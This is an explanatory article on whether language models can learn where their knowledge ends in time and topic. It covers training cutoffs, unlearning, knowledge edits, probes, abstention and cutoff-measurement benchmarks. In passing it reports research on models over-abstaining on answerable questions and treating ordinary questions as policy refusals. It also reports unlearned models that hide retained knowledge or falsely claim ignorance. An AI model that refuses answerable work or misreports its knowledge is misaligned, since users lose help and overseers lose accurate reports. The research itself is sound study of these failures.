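# Can language models learn where their knowledge ends in time and topic?

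## What it means for a model to know where its knowledge ends

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from that text, so its knowledge has limits. The text stops at some date, called the training cutoff, and covers some subjects with millions of documents and others with a handful. After the first training, developers may also add, change or remove facts. Researchers want to know whether a model can learn where these limits lie, so that it answers questions within them and says "I don't know" to questions beyond them.

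Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this question on 20 models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Many of their test questions, such as whether humans are alone in the universe, have no agreed answer. A knowledge gap is narrower, because people know the answer but the model never learned it, learned it too weakly, or has lost it.

### One question about four people

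Take the question "In which city was this person born?" and ask it about four people.

- A prime minister's child, born a month after the model's cutoff.
- Brenda Johnston, an obscure name that Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use as an example.
- A private citizen whose birthplace the model did learn, and whose details the developer later removed at her request. This is unlearning: changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.
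- Barack Obama, after an engineer has made a knowledge edit, replacing one stored fact with another, so that the model now gives Lisbon instead of Honolulu.

To answer the question about the prime minister's child honestly, the model should say that its training data stop before the birth, so it cannot know the city, and that a newer source probably has the answer. "I don't know" would be true but would leave out why the model doesn't know and where the reader could look.

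With Brenda Johnston there is no date to point to. The training text may never mention her, or may mention her once and leave too faint a trace. This kind of limit is more of a slope than an edge. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and fitted the quality of the answers with a formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

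Here P is the model's number of parameters (the weights adjusted during training), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Size and topic coverage alone explained about 60% of the variation among 16 of the models. Partway up the curve, an honest answer often has to express uncertainty.

The model should also say "I don't know" about the private citizen, but this is honest only if the removal worked. If the model can still pick her city from a list, the statement is false. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, count three things as dishonest after unlearning: confidently reconstructing the removed fact, inventing a substitute, and claiming not to know but abandoning that claim when the user asks again. Their example is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks.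 After one unlearning method, the model made up a description of the drug, and after another, it produced strings of repeated tokens. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, add that the removed answer should not fall to the very bottom of the model's ranking, because an answer that a model reliably avoids is easy to recover. These conditions require the model to describe its present state correctly, but not to report that a removal took place.

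The Obama case differs from the others because a successful edit leaves no gap in what the model holds. The model can answer "Lisbon", which is wrong but faithfully reports what it holds. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines honesty by self-knowledge (recognising what the model knows and does not know) and self-expression (stating what it knows faithfully). By that definition, the edited model is honest but mistaken. It would have more to report only if the edit left a trace, such as a surviving copy of the old fact.

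### How facts get in without a record of what is missing

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x, where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to x.

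A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, since it predicts the end of "Barack Obama was born in the city of" better if its weights hold "Honolulu". *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises how models seem to recall such facts. Early attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, gather the tokens of a name into one representation. Feed-forward layers then act roughly like a lookup table, using that representation to fetch what the weights hold about the person. A later attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

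This arrangement has no built-in way to signal that a lookup found nothing. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the basic reason, which is that training rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true. The phrase "was born in the city of" is followed by the name of a city, so a city is the best prediction even for Brenda Johnston. A model with no information about her could at best spread its probability over cities according to how many people come from each, and a reader would still see a single city named. Actual models may do worse. In experiments with invented biographies, Zucchet and colleagues found that as models began learning about the people in their training data, they also became overconfident about people they had never encountered.

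Cleaner data would not remove the problem, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern and have 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they argue, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text, as pretraining encourages. A model that always output "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would predict text very poorly. The phrase does occur in training data, but it reflects what the writer didn't know, perhaps a forum user unsure of a capital city that appears thousands of times elsewhere in the data.

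Next comes fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, commonly follows. Much of what a model learns from fine-tuning is how to respond. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two models on the same new capitals, written as plain statements. The model that had earlier practised on other capitals in five different formats then answered a list-style request correctly 97.7% of the time, while the model without that practice almost never did.

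Fine-tuning can teach a model the words "I don't know" in the same way. The examples and the scoring determine which questions the model answers with those words. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages them altogether, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, so a guess can only help. They propose stating a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) if it answers, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering improves the expected score only when p is above 0.9. A model needs some usable estimate of p to benefit from such a rule.

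### Ability, internal signal and report

Researchers use different methods to measure three separate things: whether a model can answer a question, whether its activations encode that it can, and whether its output states that it can.

Whether a model can answer a question depends on how the question is worded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) suggest asking each question in about ten equivalent wordings that add no hints. They count the knowledge as accessible if any wording produces the right answer. If none does, the model may not have learned the fact, or may have learned it only weakly. The test can overstate ignorance, because another wording might have worked. It can also understate ignorance when there are few possible answers, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

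Some knowledge may never appear in a model's answers, however the question is worded. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls knowledge hidden when a score computed inside the model ranks answers more accurately than any score computed from its outputs, and reports an average relative gap of 40%. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, likewise decoded correct answers from the middle layers of models that went on to give wrong ones. They caution that a model can't necessarily be made to produce an answer that can be decoded from it.

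The internal signal is information in a model's activations or output probabilities that separates what it knows from what it does not. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. To look for a signal in them, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses a standard form, σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, rescaled to a common range, and w and b are values learned in training. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might succeed by constructing a complicated rule of its own, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if the information already lies along one direction in the activations. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A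 score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A good probe score does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In the arithmetic problems that Goel and colleagues studied, probes detected planted errors almost perfectly but barely predicted whether the final answer would be wrong.

For probabilities, the corresponding idea is calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to decline. This happens, for example, when it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence.

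The report is the model's description, in words, of what it knows. Ability, signal and report can fail to match in four ways that matter here.

| | Can the model answer? | What do its activations register? | What does it say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident invention, warning unused | No | That it cannot | A definite answer |
| Confident invention, no warning | No | That it can | A definite answer |
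| Masked knowledge | Yes | Often that it can | "I don't know" |
| Unfounded abstention | No | Nothing that affects the report | "I don't know" |

Cheang and colleagues give an example of each kind of invention. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" has nothing stored to draw on, and its activations tend to look different from those of real recall. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association, since he lived there, and its activations look much like those behind a correct answer. Training could teach a model to put the internal signal in the Portland case into words, but there may be no such signal in the Chicago case. Even when the signal exists, the connection to words does not seem to form by itself. In a model of classical Chinese, *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that the internal separation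 grew through training while expressed uncertainty stayed flat.

Gu and colleagues use the term "masked knowledge" for knowledge that a model still has when it says it doesn't know. The private citizen's birthplace would be masked if the developer had only taught the model to decline questions about her. Unfounded abstention is the hardest of the four to notice because its transcript is identical to that of an honest abstention.

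### Why the abstention rate is not enough

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is not known. It differs from refusing a harmful request, though models can confuse the two. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offered models both options on a set of ordinary knowledge questions, and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, marked 67% of its responses as policy refusals.

A model can err by answering when it doesn't know the answer or by abstaining when it does. Training a model to say "I don't know" to everything eliminates the first error, so a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model knows where its knowledge ends. Qwen3-8B, another model that Meng and colleagues tested, abstained on every question that had no supported answer, but also on 36% of the questions that had one.

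Reporting both error rates helps only if questions are sorted correctly into known and unknown for the model being tested. Li and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that use one fixed list for all models from those that sample several answers from each model and call a question known if enough of them are correct. Fixed lists typically treat anything in Wikipedia as known, although a model may have processed a page without retaining it. Even with a correct list, unlearning can appear to have succeeded when the knowledge is only masked, because the desired result is for the model to abstain on the removed facts. Checking whether the model can still answer then requires a separate test, such as multiple-choice questions that give it no way to decline.

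### What a trained "I don't know" responds to

Abstention training is further training meant to make a model abstain on questions it cannot answer. When it appears to succeed, with both kinds of error low on new questions, researchers disagree about what the model has learned.

On one view, a model that says "I don't know" is reporting an internal signal. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites Comsa and Shanahan's useful standard that introspection requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report, so if the state were different, the report should be too. Cheang and colleagues could teach a model to decline far more reliably in Portland-type cases than in Chicago-type ones. This supports the view, because we would expect that result if the training relies on a difference already present in the activations.

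On the other view, the model reacts to surface cues, such as a recent year, a strange name or a familiar style of trick question. These cues can be very informative. Meng and colleagues trained a classifier on only the letter and word patterns of their questions, and it separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. But cues can also mislead. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that just adding an "Unknown" option led models to abstain on problems they could solve.

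The two views are hard to tell apart because the cues are usually accurate. Most events with recent dates fall after the cutoff, and most rare names are unknown to the model. Probes can't easily separate the views either, because dates and rare names also affect activations, so a probe that seems to detect ignorance may be detecting those cues. The views predict different behaviour when the model's knowledge changes but the wording of the question doesn't, for example when developers add, remove or edit a fact. A model that reads an internal signal should then change its answer about what it knows, while one that has memorised when to decline should answer as before.

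## Measuring where a model's knowledge stops in time

To answer honestly about the prime minister's child, a model has to place the birth after the end of its training data. That end is hard to find because "cutoff" can mean three different dates. The stated cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when a user asks. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model's measured knowledge drops, for a given kind of fact or source. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, one set of tests found a stated cutoff of July 2024, a self-reported cutoff of September 2021 and an effective cutoff of September 2023.

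### Why knowledge fades before the cutoff

Suppose a developer stops collecting text on 30 June. By then, reporters and Wikipedia editors have had almost six months to write about an event in early January, but only two days to write about one on 28 June. The training data will contain far more text about the January event, so the model will probably learn more about it. A model's knowledge therefore tends to become sparser over the last months before its cutoff.

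Old web pages make this slope longer. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases collections of web pages, called dumps. A 2023 dump contains many pages that nobody has updated for years, as well as copies of older pages.

Developers can also train a model further on newer text. If that text covers only some subjects, the model gains recent knowledge of just those.

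### Finding the version of a page that fits best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to estimate it from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Models usually predict text they trained on better than other text. If a page exists in many dated versions, the version with the lowest perplexity is probably close to the one that dominated the training data.

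The researchers took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every page, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1. For example, monthly averages of 12.3, 12.0 and 12.6 would become 0.5, 0 and 1. The month at 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Rescaling makes models comparable, but it hides how large the differences between months were, and some curves have a broad, shallow minimum.

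The method worked where the researchers could check it. The Pile, a public training dataset, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its creators repeated three times. Three models trained on the Pile all had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from about that month. The RedPajama models fitted versions from mid-2019 best, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model still fitted Wikipedia pages from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied them.

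To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for text resembling the Wikipedia pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. In the RedPajama data, over 80% of the copies dated from before 2023. Most developers run deduplication software to remove repeated text, but it missed many of these copies. One pair of documents in C4, a widely used web dataset, differed only in blank space. Old versions could therefore appear many times, while the new official copy usually appeared once.

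A comparison of two versions of Pythia, one of the models trained on the Pile, supports this explanation. One version was trained on the ordinary Pile and the other on a deduplicated Pile, without the repeated Wikipedia copy. The version trained on deduplicated data had no sharp minimum at March 2020, and its effective cutoff was earlier. Repetition seems to matter more than the date of the newest document, so a developer could move the effective cutoff later by deliberately repeating recent text. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) points out that researchers could trace these causes only because some developers, including Ai2, publish their training data.

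The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many companies don't release. And a model that fits the 2019 wording of a page best may still know what happened in 2022. A model's default answers can also lag behind its knowledge. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's map. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time on questions about units that the reform had absorbed into others. Many models did this even though they knew about the reform, so testing them with undated questions would wrongly suggest that they were out of date.

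### Asking about the news

A more direct approach is to ask models about dated events and look for the date after which the answers get worse. The events have to be comparable in other ways, such as how well known they are. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found that a small model got none of 324 questions right about drugs approved in the US from 2024 to 2026, but 53% right about household drugs such as Tylenol. Further checks showed that the model knew very few obscure drugs from any year, so the gap reflected the drugs' fame rather than a boundary in time.

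Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, reduced this problem by using news stories that several outlets had covered, about ten on average. They started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from the stories they selected. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week. Each question had to be impossible to answer reliably before the event. For example, they accepted a question asking for the victim of a December 2024 shooting outside a New York hotel and rejected one asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo, which never changes.

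The prompt told each model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second language model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

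The researchers then put each model's scores in date order and used changepoint detection to find sudden drops. Suppose the scores for eight successive events are

2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0

The average of all the scores is 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 6. Splitting the list after the fourth score gives two averages, 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances then add up to only 1.5. More splits never make the fit worse, so the method adds a penalty for each one. With a penalty of 2, the total is 6 with no split and 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 with one, so the method makes the split. A second split would add another 2 but could reduce the squared distances by at most 1.5, so the method stops at one. PELT, the algorithm used in LLMLagBench, searches for the set of splits with the lowest total and does not need to know the number of splits in advance.

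### What the drops look like

The table gives some of Pęzik and colleagues' results. The last column is the share of questions on which the model abstained after its final drop.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Drops in score | Abstention after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
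| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

For GPT-4o, the three kinds of cutoff agree. xAI's Grok-4 also comes close to a clean boundary. It averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events up to November 2024, and its scores then fell in two steps about six weeks apart. But when asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early.

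GPT-OSS-120B was weaker throughout. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff. After the drop, it abstained on only 32% of the questions and usually answered the rest incorrectly.

Abstention after the last drop ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. A low rate means the model makes up recent news. A high rate is safer for the user, but many questions contain a date, so a model could decline on that cue alone. Training after pretraining can greatly change how often a model abstains. Mistral Small attempted only 15 questions about events in 2025 and got them all wrong. A version that other developers had trained further got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after the cutoff, which the researchers attributed to lucky guesses and grading errors.

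The measured date also depends on how sensitive the test is. Google states the same cutoff for both Gemma models, yet the smaller model's score dropped four months before the larger one's final drop. The smaller model averaged only 0.36 even on older events, which leaves less room for a noticeable drop. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored so low throughout that the algorithm found no drop.

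### Does a partial drop show a training stage?

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of the model's initial pretraining, after which Anthropic added a more limited selection of newer text. This would fit the idea of patches, but there are reasons for doubt in their own results.

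The main one is that at least 13 of the models they tested show a drop in the same month, February 2023. These models come from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot. So many companies probably didn't end a training stage at the same time, so a shared cause seems more plausible. The questions may have become harder from that point on, or the public web data that many developers use may contain less news from later months. Cheng and colleagues mention that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent dumps and stopped collecting them. Grok-4 and GPT-4o show no drop that month, so the later questions were still answerable, but these models may have learned from more news text.

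The scores also combine the effects of lost knowledge and more frequent abstention. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 28.7% of questions before February 2023 and on 46.8% in the following period. If each abstention scored zero, as the marking scheme implies, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it answered in both periods, so the whole first drop comes from more frequent abstention. The scores don't show whether it abstained more because it knew less about the later period or because it had learned to be cautious about recent dates.

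Changepoint detection fits flat steps to every series, so a gradual decline can appear as two drops. Confirming that a drop marks a training stage would require the developer's training records, which Anthropic has not published for Claude Sonnet 4.

### How performance falls on later material

Temporal generalisation is how well a model handles material from after its training data end. Early tests often measured how well models predicted newer text. In *Dated Data*, for example, Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data end. Most words in a new article are ordinary English, however, so a model can predict much of it without knowing the news.

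Another early approach, by Zhu and colleagues, compared a model's performance on periods before and after its release date. The release date is the latest point at which the training data could end, so the "before" group can include months that the data doesn't cover. For Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, that group would include about five months after the final drop.

Scores fall much more steeply on tests that ask for specific facts, where Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.05. The effect also appears in applied tasks. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) cites an audit of five trading systems built on language models, whose Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by 51–62% after the cutoff. The systems' earlier results had benefited from knowledge of what happened next. Some researchers avoid this leak by training models only on text from before a chosen date.

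Jia also measured effective cutoffs for 15 models by asking them to recall the financial outcome for a given date, with 20 samples for each month. The cutoff was the last month for which a recall score stayed above 0.1. Three small models were guessing, so their scores never dropped sharply and Jia left their cutoffs undefined. The other 12 models' cutoffs spanned 22 months and were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates.

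Llama 3.1 70B appears in both Jia's test and LLMLagBench, and its effective cutoff depends on the task. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. In Jia's test, the model's recall of financial outcomes collapsed exactly at that cutoff, but its scores on LLMLagBench's news questions last dropped in early September. An effective cutoff therefore needs to be reported with the kind of fact it applies to.

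### The dates developers publish

Anthropic's documentation distinguishes the training data cutoff, which is the end of the broader range of data used, from the reliable knowledge cutoff, which is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4, these dates are March 2025 and January 2025. The final drop in LLMLagBench, in December 2024, is closer to the reliable knowledge cutoff, which suggests that this cutoff is more useful to users.

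The gap is larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic gives a reliable date of February 2025 and a training data date of July 2025. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* adds that the public internet data run only to February, so data from later months presumably come from other sources. Other models have no gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for both dates, although the slope described above should still make the model's knowledge of May and June 2026 thinner than its knowledge of January.

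Even one company's pages can differ in the dates they give. An earlier version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises facts about the company's models, gave March 2025 as the date up to which Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge was reliable, but a later version gave January 2025. The help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one date per model, and for Haiku 4.5 it gives the later of the two, July 2025. The current *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of Anthropic's latest models and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for both kinds of date, but the Hub's summaries of two of those models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, include neither.

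Other developers publish less. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists a single cutoff for GPT-5 (September 2024) and none for DeepSeek-V3.2. Mistral has also released models without a stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The same paper warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so a test of whether the model can predict events can't rely on that date to ensure that later events are new to it. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't change the weights or add newer information to the instructions that accompany each conversation.

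Some developers also write a cutoff date into the chat template, the fixed text that software places around a user's messages. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found cutoff dates in the templates of Llama, Mistral, GPT-OSS, Granite and SmolLM3 models. Llama's template gives December 2023, the same date that Llama 3.1 and 3.3 reported in the LLMLagBench tests. A model with the cutoff date in its prompt can give the developer's date just by copying it.

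## Internal signs of the present date and of unseen events

A copied cutoff date gives no information about a model's training data, so researchers have searched models' activations and word probabilities for a marker of the present date, or for a signal that an event happened after the training data ends. A marker of "now" would help with the question about the prime minister's child only if it stayed fixed at the end of the training data. People may use a model for a year or more after its data ends, so that date has to be distinguished from today's.

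### Two ways to find a model's current year

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. In the direct method, they gave each model ten requests such as "As of today, what is the year?" and averaged the years in its answers to get its stated year. Base models, which have had only pretraining, often fail to answer questions, so the researchers gave them unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is".

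The indirect way uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", the natural next word is "was". After "In 2060 there", it is "will". The researchers added up a model's probabilities for "was" and "were" (past) and for "is", "are" and "will" (present or future). On average, these five words took up over 90% of the probability. The implied year is the first year y for which

p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

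after the prompt "In y there". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Year in prompt | was, were | is, are, will |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 2021 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2022 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2023 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 2024 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The past tense is still ahead in 2022 and falls behind in 2023, so the implied year is 2023.

The switch should fall near the end of the training data because most text about 2015 was written later and uses the past tense, while text about 2060 can only be about the future. To check this explanation, the researchers counted tenses in the training data of the OLMo 2 models, which Ai2 pretrained on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. In counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there", the switch came at 2020 in the first collection and 2024 in the second. Between the two stages, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 for the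 smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one.

### How close the implied year is to the cutoff

Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the pretraining cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. When the prompt included a month, the average error was nine months, but more than half of the total error came from OLMo2-7B, whose implied date was January 2029.

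The average error makes the method look more precise than it is. All 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The lack of overlap between the two groups' implied years is better evidence. The implied year was 2019 or 2020 for the five models whose data end in 2020, and between 2021 and 2024 for the eight whose data end in 2023.

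Van Adrichem and colleagues also compared their method with the Wikipedia perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, which was off by 2.71 years on average. Part of this error comes from old copies of Wikipedia in the training data, because the method estimates the date of the version that is dominant there.

### Changing one year without the other

The researchers then tried to change both years, first by putting the sentence "The current year is …" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned with such prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time and always stayed within 2019–2030. Without that fine-tuning, the same model stated the right year about half the time, and its implied year was just as hard to change.

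Larger and newer models showed the same split, though less uniformly. Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year given in the prompt, but its implied year matched that year in 1.1% of cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the implied year matched in 53.3% of cases. Gemma3-4B showed the reverse pattern, with its implied year matching in 39.9% of cases and its stated year in 23.1%.

To test fine-tuning, the researchers added a constant to every number in the fine-tuning data that could be a year, and trained eight models with different constants. They also tried two kinds of knowledge edit. One changed the single fact "The current year is …", and the other changed many associations between years and verb tenses. The table shows some results for the small OLMo 2 model, with the stated year first and the implied year second.

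| Target year | Year in prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to year–tense links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

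Each edit moved the year it was aimed at, stated or implied, and barely changed the other. Fine-tuning always moved the stated year but only sometimes moved the implied year. With a target of 2058, the implied year reached 2050, although the change from past to future tense was blurred. With a target of 1988, the implied year stayed at 2020. The difference may be because pretraining text contains a vast number of past-tense sentences about the 1990s and 2000s, which fine-tuning would have to overcome, and very little about the 2040s.

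The stated year seems to come mainly from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models answered the ten prompts with widely scattered years, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After Ai2's fine-tuning, they answered all ten with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned without any examples containing a possible year, the answers still agreed, but on 2021. Fine-tuning on instructions was therefore enough to make the model give a consistent year, and the dates in the examples helped determine which year it gave.

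A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore poor evidence that a model can locate the end of its data. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the split between the two years as an inconsistency, which it is for a developer who wants a model to write as if it were 2026. However, a model's estimate of where its data end should not change when it is told that the year is 2029, because this gives it no new knowledge.

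The implied year follows the training data only as long as nobody separately changes the link between years and tenses. One edit to year–tense links moved the implied year to 1988 but presumably left most of the model's knowledge of the 1990s and 2000s in place.

### A signal tied to year numbers

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the source of the implied year in OLMo2-7B's activations. They found a single direction, at the last token of the year, that controls tense. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt about a future year into a prompt about a past year, the model switched from "was" to "is" or "will". The swap worked from layer 4 to layer 22, while a random direction had no systematic effect.

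In the early layers, however, the direction responds to any number that looks like a year. Values taken from sums such as "999 − 1 + 1789 is" set the tense as if 1789 were a date, with over 90% success in several early layers. Success falls to 35% by layer 20, so the later layers seem to distinguish dates from other numbers better.

The signal also disappears when the prompt names an event without its year. The researchers tried 29 phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. The OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense throughout, even for events years after their training data ends. This matters for the question about the prime minister's child, because a user may ask where the child was born without mentioning a date.

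Other ways of locating a model's present give inconsistent results. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the base models for the most recent winner or holder of 18 titles. The models gave an answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older one 81% of the time. Li, Yao and colleagues (*The Other Mind*, 2025) asked models to rate how similar pairs of years are, on the theory that neighbouring years seem most different close to the present. Their ratings put the present at 2024 for GPT-4o but at 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose data end in December 2023. The researchers thought other factors affected these estimates too much for them to be usable, and fixed the present at 2025 in their main analyses.

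### Why probes can separate old events from new ones

A different approach is to look for a signal that marks the event itself as new. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues reported that probes on models' activations could separate headlines from before and after the cutoff with about 90% accuracy. But new headlines also differ from old ones in dates, names, topics and style, and a probe could use any of these.

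Dates are the easiest cue to measure. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote 784 questions about events before and after the cutoff. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B separated the two groups with 98.2% accuracy. But simple classifiers given only the questions' text reached 94.0–95.2%, mostly because nearly every question in the later group names a year. Kazei therefore treats the probe's result as a check that the date cue works, not as evidence about the model's knowledge.

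Errors in the question set strengthen this point. According to the dataset's dates, 107 questions in the "after" group have answers from before the cutoff, 74 of them by more than a month. At 98.2% accuracy, the probe disagreed with only about 14 labels, so it must have put most of those 107 questions in the "after" group too. Some of the recorded dates are wrong, but the probe was probably recognising a kind of question more than a point in time.

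The date cue also affects the model's answers. Kazei included 153 questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered all of them and got 102 wrong. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions in the "after" group.

A probe that beats the text-only classifiers may still be detecting something other than the boundary. Within the "after" group, Kazei's probe was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than a text-only classifier at predicting which questions the model would decline and which it would answer wrongly. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into words, the top ten were all forms of "as". The model's abstentions nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had detected the opening the model was about to write.

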